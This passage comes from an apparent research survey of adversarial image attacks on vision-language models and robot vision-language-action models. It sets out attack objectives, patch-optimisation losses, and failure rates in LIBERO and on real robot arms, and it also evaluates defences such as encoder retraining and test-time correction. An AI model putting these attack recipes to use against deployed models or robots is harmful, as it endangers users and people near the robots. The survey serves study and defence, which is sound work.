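However, attacks don't always harm captions more than answers. Under the strongest X-Transfer pattern, LLaVA lost 29.6% of its caption score, 31.5% of its accuracy on OK-VQA and 40.3% of its accuracy on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Which attack does more damage also depends on the task. The attack from *Break the Visual Perception* harmm­ed the captions of LLaVA-1.5-7B less than the attack of Mei and colleagues did (a CIDEr score of 12.2 versus 7.1), but it lowered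 accuracy on VQAv2 more (to 21.4% versus 38.4%).

A model's score on POPE, a test for invented objects, can also fall because the model overlooks objects that are there. POPE asks whether a given object is in the picture. The attack of Mei and colleagues lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 score from 84.5 to 42.8, and they conclude that it could make models invent more objects. But F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model finds. When half of the objects asked about are present, a score of 42.8 means that the model misses at least 45% of those present, but it may not have invented any. The result is therefore stronger evidence that LLaVA overlooked objects than that it invented them.

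### Finding an object from a phrase

Fang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues also tested visual grounding, both on the RefCOCO+ collection. The table gives the percentage of objects located correctly on its validation set. Where a cell has two figures, the noise came from the other two models in the order ALBEF, TCL, X-VLM:

| Victim | No attack | C-PGC from the victim | C-PGC from other models | DO-UAP from the victim | DO-UAP from other models |
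|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 58.4 | 37.1 | 42.2, 37.6 | 40.7 | 53.3, 56.7 |
| TCL | 59.6 | 39.0 | 43.6, 39.5 | 49.6 | 56.7, 58.2 |
| X-VLM | 70.8 | 33.1 | 51.8, 52.7 | 65.1 | 65.2, 65.1 |

C-PGC looks much stronger, but it also replaces a word in the phrase, and as with HRA, that word may be the one that identifies the object.

The transfer results suggest that the word causes much of the drop in accuracy. ALBEF's grounding accuracy falls to 37.6% when C-PGC is computed on X-VLM and to 37.1% when it is computed on ALBEF itself. In text retrieval on Flickr30K, the failure rate was 24.5% with X-VLM as the surrogate and 90.1% with ALBEF. Noise that transfers so poorly in retrieval is unlikely to explain the nearly equal grounding results.

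DO-UAP shows a similar pattern on X-VLM, where grounding accuracy is about 65% whichever model the attack was computed on. Yet DO-UAP computed on X-VLM made 97.4% of that model's text retrievals fail on Flickr30K. An attack can therefore make retrieval fail almost completely while reducing grounding accuracy only slightly. A model may still find "the dog on the left" if the patch vectors retain enough information about shapes and positions.

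Fang and colleagues also report that C-PGC lowered visual entailment accuracy by nearly 20%. They present this result only for reference because many of the dataset's labels are wrong. The attack again alters both the text and the image.

### Prompts with several images

An attacker may control only some of the pictures in a prompt. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) computed universal patterns for this case, with a limit of 12/255, and added two of them to the pictures in each prompt. Its objective lowers the probability of correct words and moves the language model's internal states away from their normal values, but doesn't measure the distance between images and texts. It also increases attention from unaltered parts of the prompt to the altered pictures, so an altered picture can interfere with the model's use of a picture the attacker didn't alter.

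The patterns, computed on a model called Mantis-CLIP, had an average success rate of 75.8% across seven models and five collections of questions, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier attack in each test. The earlier attacks included C-PGC and ETU, which were designed for single images.

These rates probably overstate the effect of all the attacks, because they count every incorrect answer to an altered prompt, which seems to include questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. On NLVR2, where the model decides whether a statement about two pictures is true, guessing would give a rate of 50%, and LAMP's average was 59.7%. LAMP also had a higher rate on Qwen-VL-Chat (79.9%), which was not used to make its noise, than on Mantis-CLIP (71.9%). Noise seldom works better on a new model, so ordinary errors may account for part of the difference. LAMP's advantage of 19.5 percentage points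 over earlier attacks is more informative, because all the attacks were tested on the same questions.

It is unclear how much the spreading effect contributes. On one collection, the full attack succeeded 73.4% of the time on Mantis-CLIP. Without the loss that increases attention to altered pictures, the success rate was 70.3% in the main results but 61.1% in an appendix.

### Disrupting an answer and choosing it

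An untargeted attack succeeds if it moves the image vectors anywhere that leads to a wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to move them into the much smaller region that leads to a chosen answer. On an unknown model, noise may push the vectors out of their normal region without bringing them near the target region. Liu and Lao (2026) found in *VisInject* that attacks meant to plant chosen content disturbed 66.4% of 6,615 replies but left a trace of that content in only 0.756%.

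The gap between changing a caption and controlling it depends on the attacker's access and on how closely the output has to match the target. Lapid and Sipper had access to the victim model's image encoder, and a targeted version of their attack often made ViT-GPT2 write the exact caption of a second picture. Liu, Chen and Hu used thousands of queries to the model to compute printed patches that produced a chosen sentence about 70% of the time. Attackers can therefore control captions in some cases, but a high rate of changed captions isn't evidence of control.

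### Image generators

An image attack can affect a generator only if the generator takes an image as input. Standard text-to-image generation starts from a written prompt, so an early attack on Stable Diffusion altered only the prompt. In one case from *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (2023), adding a few characters moved the prompt's text vector and lowered the CLIP score between the text and the generated picture from 0.293 to 0.217.

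Altered pictures can affect generated images through image-prompt adapters. An adapter such as IP-Adapter computes CLIP vectors for a reference picture and feeds them to the generator alongside the written prompt, so the result imitates the picture's content or style. Jia, Miao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapter Shield* that the standard IP-Adapter uses CLIP's pooled vector, while IP-Adapter Plus uses many vectors from inside the encoder.

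An untargeted attack should affect the standard version most directly, because it changes the vector that the generator takes as input. Shifting an image away from all texts together does nothing against a classifier, but it might change the generated picture, since the generator doesn't rank texts. The result might be another subject, a vague version of the original or a distorted picture. Apparently no one has published a test of this using noise that moves an image away from its paired text.

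The most closely related tests are of noise that protects pictures from imitation. Jia and colleagues move the image vector towards a scrambled version of itself, which someone with the right password can unscramble. Their attack therefore has a fixed target vector and no cross-modal term. On 50 paintings, with a noise budget of 21/255, it lowered the cosine similarity between protected and original vectors to 0.02 for IP-Adapter and 0.24 for IP-Adapter Plus. Four older protections, designed to stop people from training a generator on the pictures, left the similarity at 0.72 or higher.

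Changing one kind of CLIP vector again only partly changed the other. When Jia and colleagues computed noise for only one of the two adapters, the cosine fell to 0.13 for that adapter but only to 0.51 for the other. Computing noise for both lowered it to 0.19. Light JPEG compression undid much of the protection and raised the cosines to 0.69 for IP-Adapter and 0.67 for IP-Adapter Plus.

These figures measure the generator's inputs, not the pictures it produces. The same seems true of the study's scores for faces, which use a face-recognition encoder instead of CLIP. Jia and colleagues describe these scores as comparing generated faces with the originals, but elsewhere they report identical values as similarities between protected and original input pictures. The only score that clearly measures the output is the share of generated faces with visible abnormalities, which rose from zero to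 15% with one face adapter and 16% with another. The example pictures show changed results, but they can't establish how often this happens.

*Anti-Reference* (2024) reports that its protective noise works against seven methods of generating pictures from reference images, and its tests include IP-Adapter. Its measures include automatic ratings of image quality and beauty, which can show that a picture is spoiled but not that it shows a different subject.

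Noise on an image can even bring the generated picture closer to a text. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) reports that edits of photographs protected with noise often matched the written instruction more closely than edits of the originals. The editing model uses CLIP only for the instruction and encodes the photograph with another network, so this isn't a test of CLIP's image vectors. A similar effect is plausible with an adapter, however, since the written prompt may have more influence on the result if noise removes useful information about the reference picture.

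Other generators use CLIP as a guide, changing a picture step by step to raise its cosine with the prompt. If the process starts from an altered photograph and uses its caption as the prompt, each step raises the cosine that the attack lowered. The attack would probably have a lasting effect only if the generator also had to stay close to the altered photograph. This, too, seems to be untested.

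## Experiments with simulated robots

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually make one by retraining a vision-language model on recordings of robots, so it inherits an image encoder that a patch or faint noise can disturb. Unlike a wrong caption, a wrong movement changes what the robot's camera sees next, so one misread image can affect the rest of the task.

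### From an image to a movement

OpenVLA, the open model that most of these studies attack, computes each movement in four steps:

1. Two image encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, divide the camera image into small squares and compute vectors for each. SigLIP, like CLIP, learned by matching images with texts.
2. A projector converts these vectors to the format of the language model's word vectors.
3. The language model processes them together with the word vectors of the instruction and produces action tokens instead of words.
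4. A decoder turns the tokens into seven numbers, which tell the arm how to move and rotate in three dimensions and whether to open or close its gripper.

The arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, write this loop as

$$a_t=f(x_t,\,l),\qquad s_{t+1}=\mathcal{T}(s_t,\,a_t)$$

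Here $x_t$ is the image at step $t$, $l$ the instruction, $a_t$ the movement and $s_t$ the state of the robot and its surroundings. $\mathcal{T}$ describes how a movement changes that state.

The tests allow between 220 and 520 steps per task. If every step had an independent 1% chance of an error that ruins the task, a robot would complete 11% of the 220-step tasks and 0.5% of the 520-step ones. Actual errors are not independent. A patch that stays in view may bias every movement in the same direction, and a bias of 1 millimetre per step adds up to 10 centimetres after 100 steps. But the model receives an image of the result of each movement, so it can correct the robot's course if it still recognises the object the robot has to reach.

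The shared embedding space in these models is the input space of the language model. Training rewards correct outputs and doesn't require the embedding of a picture of a bowl to have high cosine similarity with the embedding of the word "bowl".

### The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), which computes a universal patch in this space. EDPA needs the parameters that produce the image and word vectors, but not the rest of the language model. Two earlier patches, UADA and UPA, from *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang et al.), are optimized directly to cause wrong movements and require access to the whole model.

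EDPA maximises a weighted sum of two losses. The text-related loss is

$$L_{align}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p'_i,w_j)\big|$$

where $p_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th square in the clean image, $p'_i$ the vector of the same square once the image carries the patch, and $w_j$ the vector of the $j$-th word in the instruction. The bars make both directions count equally. If a square has a cosine of 0.10 with "bowl", raising it to 0.30 increases the loss as much as lowering it to −0.10. The loss therefore disturbs the match between image and instruction without specifically pushing them apart.

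With all vectors scaled to length 1, each term equals $|(\hat p'_i-\hat p_i)\cdot\hat w_j|$, which is how far the image vector moves along the direction of one word vector. The loss can rise only if the image vectors move, and movement at a right angle to all the word vectors doesn't affect it. It is therefore closer to an image-only term than its name suggests.

The other loss is openly image-only, and contrastive:

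$$L_{patch}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\cos(p_i,p'_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(p_i,p'_j)/\tau}}$$

Raising this sum makes a square's clean vector resemble the altered vectors at other positions more than the one at its own. The model then has difficulty identifying what is where. The sum covers all squares, including those the patch doesn't touch.

The paper swaps the headings of these two formulas. The text-related formula is the one that contains word vectors. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) uses nearly the same text-related formula and also describes it as a measure of the match between image and instruction.

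Xu and colleagues give the image-only loss a weight of 0.8 and the text-related loss a weight of 0.2. They divide each loss by a running average of its size, so that the weights determine how much each one contributes. The patch measures 50 by 50 pixels and covers 5% of a 224 by 224 image. They update it 50,000 times, using 16 images per update.

### Results in the LIBERO simulator

LIBERO is a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Its Spatial, Object and Goal suites test spatial relations, different objects and different goals, and its Long suite contains tasks with several stages. Each suite has ten tasks, and Xu and colleagues ran each task 50 times and averaged three such experiments. The table gives the percentage of attempts that failed without a patch, with a patch of random noise, and with EDPA:

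| Suite | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1 / 34.8 / 100.0 | 1.4 / 8.1 / 39.7 | 3.5 / 4.0 / 29.8 |
| Object | 12.0 / 39.2 / 100.0 | 2.0 / 15.9 / 52.3 | 2.3 / 4.3 / 39.5 |
| Goal | 26.9 / 37.9 / 100.0 | 2.8 / 5.1 / 80.8 | 12.0 / 17.5 / 44.3 |
| Long | 48.1 / 74.9 / 100.0 | 4.9 / 28.1 / 86.4 | 40.8 / 51.9 / 70.7 |

OpenVLA failed every attempt with the EDPA patch, but random noise also raised its average failure rate from 25% to 47%, more than a quarter of the increase that EDPA caused. UADA and UPA both raised the average failure rate to 97%, so OpenVLA is too fragile for this test to rank the three attacks.

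π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with improved fine-tuning, resisted the attacks better. Both also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the additional view helps. The models differ in many other ways, so the extra camera may not be the reason.

A patch computed on the Spatial suite also made OpenVLA fail every attempt in the other three suites. Patches computed on a model's base version, before its adaptation to LIBERO, transferred less well. With these patches, the average failure rates were 75% for OpenVLA, 30% for OpenVLA-OFT and 24% for π0, which fails 19% of the time with random noise.

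*Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) disturbs the same projected image vectors with faint noise instead of a visible patch. It reports attack success close to 100% with the noise limited to 4/255 and fewer than 10% of the squares changed.

### Why some patches look like robot arms

The EDPA, UADA and UPA patches all contain shapes that resemble a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suspect that the image encoders have overfitted to robot arms, because an arm fills much of every training image. π0's robot training included wrist-camera images from the beginning, which might explain both its lower failure rates and why the patches computed on it look less like arms.

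*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) supports part of this explanation. It finds that a UADA patch produces strong robot-like features at its own position, although UADA's objective involves only movements. The model may then misjudge where its arm is. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) deliberately exploits this weakness by suppressing the features of the real arm and drawing the model's attention to the patch.

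However, a patch doesn't need to look like an arm. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) present UPA-RFAS, an attack that, like EDPA, computes a patch mainly from image vectors. Its patch shows no arm-like shapes.

### How much the text-related losses add

Xu and colleagues varied the weight of the image-only loss from 0 to 1. OpenVLA failed at every setting, so its results can't be used to tell which loss matters. On OpenVLA-OFT, the attack was strongest when the text-related loss had a weight of 0.8, but the differences were small. On π0, the failure rate rose clearly as the image-only loss gained weight. The text-related loss therefore gave no consistent benefit, and on π0 it took weight away from the more effective image-only loss.

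UPA-RFAS is a second test, with losses that act deeper in the language model. A contrastive loss and a plain distance loss move image vectors away from their clean versions. An attention loss makes the words of the instruction attend to the patch instead of the relevant objects. A semantic loss moves the vectors under the patch away from the instruction and towards standard phrases such as "pick up" and "left".

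Lu, Yu and colleagues computed the patch on OpenVLA, using recordings of real robots, and tested it on OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO. These are the average failure rates when they removed parts of the attack:

| Version of UPA-RFAS | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| No patch | 3.0% |
| Complete attack | 38.5% |
| Without the attention loss | 37.5% |
| Without the semantic loss | 36.5% |
| Without the plain distance loss | 36.0% |
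| Without the contrastive image loss | 29.3% |
| Without either image loss | 14.3% |

The semantic loss adds 2 percentage points to the failure rate, and the two image losses together add 24. Each average comes from 400 attempts, so chance alone can easily produce a difference of 3 points. With only verbs as the standard phrases, the failure rate was 28.8%, and with only direction words it was 25.0%. Both rates are lower than without any semantic loss, so a text-based loss can weaken an attack if its words are poorly chosen.

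Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, offer the explanation that vision-language models' vectors for robot images and instructions match poorly even before any attack, because the models learn from ordinary images and texts. In that case, EDPA's text-related loss has little to disrupt, and most of the effect comes from the image-only loss.

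This explanation is plausible, but Pang and colleagues did not test EDPA with one loss removed. They computed several patches on Prismatic-7B, the vision-language model from which developers made OpenVLA and another robot model, UniVLA. Each patch covered 5% of the image at a random position. The table gives average failure rates on LIBERO:

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 6.9% |
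| Plain grey | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Random noise | 51.0% | 32.5% |
| EDPA | 53.8% | 40.9% |
| UPA-RFAS, image losses only | 58.5% | 44.2% |
| Pang and colleagues, image losses only | 64.5% | 52.0% |
| Pang and colleagues, image and instruction losses | 66.8% | 54.1% |

EDPA is the only earlier attack in this comparison that uses the instruction, yet it does less damage than either image-only attack. On OpenVLA, it does hardly more damage than a grey square. Pang and colleagues' instruction loss suppresses evidence of the named objects, attributes and relations in a middle layer of the language model. On its own, this loss causes more failures than random noise, and it adds about 2 points when combined with their image losses.

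A semantic loss raised the failure rate much more in the experiments of Wang, Han and colleagues. Their attacker sees only the first few frames of a task and must compute one patch for the rest. The semantic loss shifts the model's attention for each noun, such as "bowl", to a different place in the image. If the centre of attention for a noun moves from $(x,y)$ to $(\hat x,\hat y)$, the attacker tries to increase $(\hat x-x)^2+(\hat y-y)^2$. A movement loss also steers the arm towards sharp turns. With 30 frames, the complete attack made OpenVLA fail 81% of attempts on average, compared with 64% without the semantic loss and 67% without the movement loss. On Hume, a model with a different architecture, the semantic loss raised the average failure rate from 74% to 84%.

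This result doesn't contradict the small gains in the other studies. The attack has no image-only loss, so only its semantic loss disrupts how the model processes the image. That loss also measures a shift in attention rather than the distance between image and text vectors. UPA-RFAS has an attention loss too, but its strong image losses may leave little for the attention loss to add.

In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) alter the image and the instruction together to maximise the change in cosine similarity between squares of the image and words of the instruction. OpenVLA failed in 95.6% to 100% of attempts, depending on the suite used to compute the attack. A patch on the robot's arm that they optimised only for wrong movements also caused failures in 100% of attempts. This contradicts their conclusion that breaking the match between image and instruction is necessary,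 as well as sufficient, to make the robot fail. The experiment that alters both inputs can't separate their effects. The failure rates may also be too high, since Yan and colleagues ran each task only five times and stopped after 200 steps, even on the long tasks.

### Low failure rates without robustness

π0 and its successor π0.5 generate movements by flow matching. They start with random numbers and refine them in ten steps into a short series of movements, guided by the image and the instruction. Pang and colleagues found that π0.5 failed only 6% to 8% of attempts with their patches, compared with 5% for random noise. They suggest that training had changed the original image representation too much for the attack to transfer, and that the repeated refinement smooths out disturbances.

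Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, cast doubt on the idea of smoothing. Their patch changes the first refinement step as much as possible. When they applied the disturbance only at that step, its effect at first shrank but then grew about threefold during the remaining steps. They placed the patch over the gripper in the wrist-camera image and counted the share of previously solvable tasks that it broke:

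| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| EDPA | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 99.3% |

On π0, DRIFT used a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, while EDPA had no effect at that size and needed 64 by 64. All patches on π0.5 were 64 by 64. EDPA did less harm to π0.5 than random noise, but π0.5 failed almost completely under an attack with a different objective. A low failure rate under an attack on image vectors is therefore poor evidence that a robot model is robust. DRIFT needs the parameters of the exact model it attacks. A patch computed on π0 made π0.5 fail only 8.9% of the tasks it could otherwise solve.

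A small change in movement can be enough to make a task fail. Tae and Lee measured how far each patch moved the model's commands, as a percentage of the largest possible deviation. On π0, the average was 3.6% for random noise, 5.4% for EDPA and 8.5% for DRIFT. In the five tasks they examined closely, the robot closed its gripper within the first seven steps, long before it reached an object. Without the patch, it did so after about 46 steps. The arm kept moving with its gripper closed, so it could no longer complete the task even if it approached the object well.

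### Retraining the image encoder

Xu and colleagues also tried to repair OpenVLA by retraining its image encoder $\mathcal{E}$. The language model stayed the same, so the new encoder had to produce vectors that it could still use. With $\mathcal{E}_0$ for the original encoder, $v$ for a clean image and $v\oplus\delta$ for the image with a patch, the training minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\|\mathcal{E}(v)-\mathcal{E}_0(v)\|^2+\tfrac12\,\|\mathcal{E}(v\oplus\delta)-\mathcal{E}_0(v)\|^2$$

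The left-hand part preserves the vectors of clean images, and the right-hand part trains the encoder to produce the same vectors when a patch is present. The program keeps updating the patch with the EDPA method and starts a new one every 1,000 steps, so the encoder trains on many different patches.

The table gives the percentage of failed attempts after retraining:

| Suite | No patch | Random noise | EDPA | UADA | UPA |
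|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 17.9 | 19.4 | 39.4 | 65.4 | 46.6 |
| Object | 17.3 | 16.0 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 43.9 |
| Goal | 22.8 | 23.0 | 73.9 | 91.6 | 68.3 |
| Long | 49.0 | 50.2 | 91.2 | 97.4 | 86.7 |

The defence almost removed the effect of random noise and barely changed performance without a patch. It lowered EDPA's average failure rate from 100% to 66%, but on the long tasks the robot still failed nine times out of ten. It protected less well against UADA, where the failure rate fell from 97% to 78%, so training on one kind of patch only partly prepares the encoder for another.

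Xu and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed the test patches for the retrained encoder. If they did not, an attacker with access to the new parameters could probably do more damage, as happened when Hu and colleagues recomputed their infrared pattern against a retrained model. Xu and colleagues also point out that a training patch sometimes hides an important object. The loss then trains the encoder to represent an object that is not visible in the image.

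Filtering the camera image was less effective. In tests by Wang, Han and colleagues, JPEG compression lowered the average failure rate from 81.0% to 79.2%, and blurring lowered it to 80.2%.

### What the simulator leaves out

In most of these tests, the program pastes the patch into the camera image, so the patch stays fully visible even when the arm should cover it. For models with two cameras, Xu and colleagues paste a separate patch into each view. A real patch would appear in both views as the same object, and its position in the wrist camera's image would change whenever the arm moved. Pang and colleagues vary the angle, brightness and position of their patches while computing them, but they also did not test a physical robot.

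Lu, Yu and colleagues use "physical" for patches computed from recordings of real robots but tested in the LIBERO simulator. On one version of OpenVLA-OFT, such a patch raised the average failure rate from 1.8% to 59.8%, whereas a patch computed from simulated images raised it to 94.3%. The team attributes the difference partly to the smoother movements of real robots, which can compensate for some errors, but that can't explain a difference measured in a simulator. A more likely cause is a mismatch between the real images used to compute the patch and the simulated images used to test it.

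They also report trials on a real robot, with three tasks and three runs of each. The robot failed every time, wherever the patch was. With only nine runs and no random patch for comparison, the trials show that such failures are possible but give no useful estimate of how often they happen.

The best physical evidence comes from Wang, Han and colleagues. They printed a patch 18 centimetres square, mounted it facing an overhead camera, and let OpenVLA control a real arm. In 50 runs per condition, the robot put a bottle into a pot 72% of the time without the patch and 12% with it. Its success at moving a toy tiger between two bowls fell from 58% to 8%. These differences are much too large to be due to chance. But the team did not test a plain or random printed patch, and in a simulation by Pang and colleagues, a grey square raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 21 percentage points. An unfamiliar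 object in view could therefore account for part of the drop, though probably not all of it. The attack used attention and movement losses, so the experiment did not test a loss that compares image and text vectors.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) transferred patches from simulation to a real two-armed robot and tested two models on five tasks. It reports drops in success of 81.4% and 82.2% "compared to simulation", but also describes such figures as transfer rates, so they may be the share of the simulated effect that remained on the real robot.

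Failure rates also don't measure danger. LIBERO counts the same failure whether a robot stops moving or knocks a glass off the table.

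## Trials of defences

Developers can retrain the image encoder on altered images, correct suspicious images before the model uses them, detect altered images and reject them, or clean every image with a filter. Zhou and colleagues' trials against AdvCLIP's patch and Xu and colleagues' retraining of OpenVLA's encoder gave partial protection at best. The trials below had better results, but nearly all used noise computed separately for each image, and in many the attacker knew nothing about the defence.

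### Hidden gradients and uninformed attackers

A defence can stop an attack that relies on gradients without removing the harmful changes. Suppose a program rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the encoder runs. All values from 97 to 103 become 96, so a tiny change to one of them has no effect and the gradient is zero. Projected gradient descent then has no direction to follow, so the model looks robust. But raising a value from 103 to 105 changes the rounded value from 96 to 112. An attacker who ignores the rounding when computing the gradient can still find such changes.

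Researchers call this problem gradient masking, and they call an attack that takes the defence into account an adaptive attack. If the defence contains random steps, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If it contains a detector, the attacker adds the detector's score to the objective.

In many trials with CLIP, hidden gradients don't affect the attack because it is computed without the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes the standard test for defences that work at test time: researchers compute the noise on undefended CLIP, then apply the defence to the altered images. Papers call this test white-box, although the attack takes no account of the defence. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) says that existing test-time defences are still vulnerable to attacks designed to get around them.

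Accuracy under the worst possible attack can't rise with the budget, because every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255. It also can't exceed the accuracy on clean images, because leaving the image unchanged is allowed. If a published result breaks either rule, the test was weak, because the attack missed more harmful changes within its budget.

### Retraining the encoder

Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in 2023. It takes labelled ImageNet pictures, finds noise that raises the classification loss, and adjusts CLIP's image encoder to lower the loss on the noisy pictures:

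$$\min_f \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} -\log\frac{e^{\cos(f(x_i+\delta),\,g(t_{y_i}))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f(x_i+\delta),\,g(t_k))/\tau}}$$

TeCoA preserves the match between a picture and the text of its class. Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in its loss. The loss includes only the texts of the ImageNet classes, so training can distort the match between pictures and any other text. It also depends only on cosines, so training can change the length of the image vectors arbitrarily, which can harm vision-language models that use the unscaled vectors.

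Their own method, FARE (2024), uses no texts or labels. With $f_0$ for the original encoder, it minimises

$$\sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \|f(x_i+\delta)-f_0(x_i)\|^2$$

The noise moves the altered picture as far as possible from its original vector, as in an image-only attack, and training pulls it back. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this also protects the match with texts. For any text $t$,

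$$|\cos(f(x),g(t))-\cos(f_0(x),g(t))| \le \frac{2}{\|f_0(x)\|}\,\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|$$

If the original vector has length 10 and the new one lies 0.5 away, the cosine with any text vector can change by at most 0.1. The proof works for any two vectors, so the same limit applies to an altered picture. The right text is certain to stay first only if it leads by more than 0.2, because its own cosine may fall by 0.1 while a rival's rises by 0.1. Leads in CLIP are often smaller, so the theorem explains why FARE helps but guarantees little for a particular picture.

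Both methods need only two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation for CLIP's original training. Developers can put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's CIDEr scores on MSCOCO and its accuracy on VQAv2, each for clean images, then for noise of 2/255 and 4/255:

| Encoder (noise limit in training) | Captions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
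| Original CLIP | 115.5 / 4.0 / 3.1 | 74.5 / 2.9 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 98.4 / 44.2 / 30.3 | 66.9 / 33.8 / 21.8 |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 / 53.6 / 31.0 | 71.7 / 34.9 / 23.0 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 / 50.9 / 35.3 | 63.2 / 41.0 / 31.7 |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 / 57.1 / 40.9 | 68.3 / 40.7 / 30.5 |

FARE reduces performance on clean images less than TeCoA does and usually protects better, though not on every task. Even the best encoder loses 60% of its caption score under attack at 4/255. These figures are more credible than most because the attacker had full access to the defended model, and an encoder retrained in this way has ordinary gradients. The attack computed new noise for each image, so the test doesn't directly measure protection against universal patches.

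Nie and colleagues compared TeCoA and FARE for classification on 16 image collections, using CLIP's ViT-B/16. Average accuracy on clean images fell from 63.6% to 43.6% with TeCoA and to 50.1% with FARE. TeCoA kept more accuracy than FARE on ImageNet (56.3% compared with 48.0%), but on Food101, a collection of food photographs, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 30.6% with TeCoA and to 47.0% with FARE. This distortion is to be expected because TeCoA's loss is tied to ImageNet's class texts.

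In the same study, the retrained encoders do surprisingly well under attack. FARE's accuracy on ImageNet falls only from 48.0% to 46.2% when noise of 4/255 moves the images away from their texts. On one dataset, TeCoA is more accurate under attack than on clean images. Nie and colleagues probably computed the noise on the original CLIP, in which case these figures measure how well the attack transfers to a retrained model.

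In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) found far less protection with a smaller encoder and the same noise limit. Averaged over 13 collections, accuracy fell from 35.6% to 8.5% with TeCoA and from 46.5% to 4.1% with FARE. The versions of TeCoA and FARE they tested may have been trained with a smaller noise limit, which would explain part of the difference.

### Training against several descriptions

The effectiveness of TeCoA's noise depends on the texts used to compute it. Zhang and colleagues found that noise computed against a single template often has no effect on an image's match with richer descriptions. An encoder trained on such noise may learn to resist changes in one direction but remain vulnerable to changes in others.

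Their method, Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning (2026), works like this:

1. A language model, or one that also accepts images, writes several descriptions of each class.
2. A filter scores how relevant each description is and keeps the best ones. This should remove inventions, such as a description of a dog as a winged mythical creature.
3. The program computes noise that lowers the image's average cosine with the remaining descriptions.
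4. It adjusts the image encoder to raise that average again.

Moving the image from one description towards another achieves little, as in Set-level Guidance Attack, which uses an image's five captions. The text encoder doesn't change during training, so the descriptions' vectors need computing only once.

Zhang and colleagues report that their retrained encoder had, on average, at least 3.85% higher robust accuracy than earlier methods on 15 datasets not used for training. It also had the second-highest clean accuracy of the methods compared. The advantage extended to unfamiliar templates and to image-text retrieval, which suggests that the encoder did not merely learn the wording of the descriptions. They assume the attacker has the retrained encoder and the correct labels, so the attack can target the defence directly. They consider only limited noise over the whole image, not a patch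 that replaces part of it.

### Correcting an image with a filtered copy

Retraining lowers accuracy on every image, including unaltered ones. Test-time defences try to avoid this by leaving the encoder mostly unchanged and correcting only images that look suspicious.

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) presents an early defence for CLIP that adds new noise to move the image vector away from its current position. This can move the vector out of the region where the attack put it, but does not direct it back to the correct region.

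Contrastive Spectral Rectification (CSR), by Nie and colleagues, adds a direction and uses a low-pass filter, which keeps broad shapes and gradual changes in an image but removes fine detail. When the team applied the filter, CLIP's vectors changed slowly for clean images but sharply for attacked ones. About 90% of the strength of the attack gradients lay in medium and fine detail. An attack restricted to broad patterns needed a perturbation of 16/255 to do as much damage as an ordinary attack at 2/255.

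CSR corrects an image in four steps:

1. Filter the image, and compute the cosine between the vectors of the original and filtered versions.
2. If the cosine is at least 0.85, treat the image as clean and leave it alone.
3. Otherwise, add a correction of at most 4/255 in three steps. Each step makes the corrected image more similar to the filtered version and less similar to the image as received.
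4. Of the versions tried, keep the one that best meets both aims.

With $x$ for the received image, $x_{low}$ for the filtered one and $\delta$ for the correction, the quantity to raise is

$$\cos(f(x+\delta),f(x_{low}))-\cos(f(x+\delta),f(x))$$

The first correction step can only follow the filtered image, because the other term's gradient starts at zero, as it does in an image-only attack. Filtering alone would lose useful detail, so the program uses the filtered image as a guide and doesn't classify it directly.

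CSR lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 63.9% to 62.5%, and average clean accuracy over 16 datasets from 63.6% to 62.9%. Under attack with noise of 1/255, the average was 58.1%, compared with 1.0% for undefended CLIP. Processing a clean image took 4.2 milliseconds on one graphics card, up from 3.4, and processing an attacked image took 26.2 milliseconds.

### Correcting an image with an implanted probe

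Backdoor as Probe (BaP), a defence from Wang and Zhang's group, detects attacks by their effects inside the encoder. A backdoor is normally a hidden modification that an attacker makes so that a model reacts to a secret trigger. In BaP, the defender implants one so that the encoder reacts to typical attack noise.

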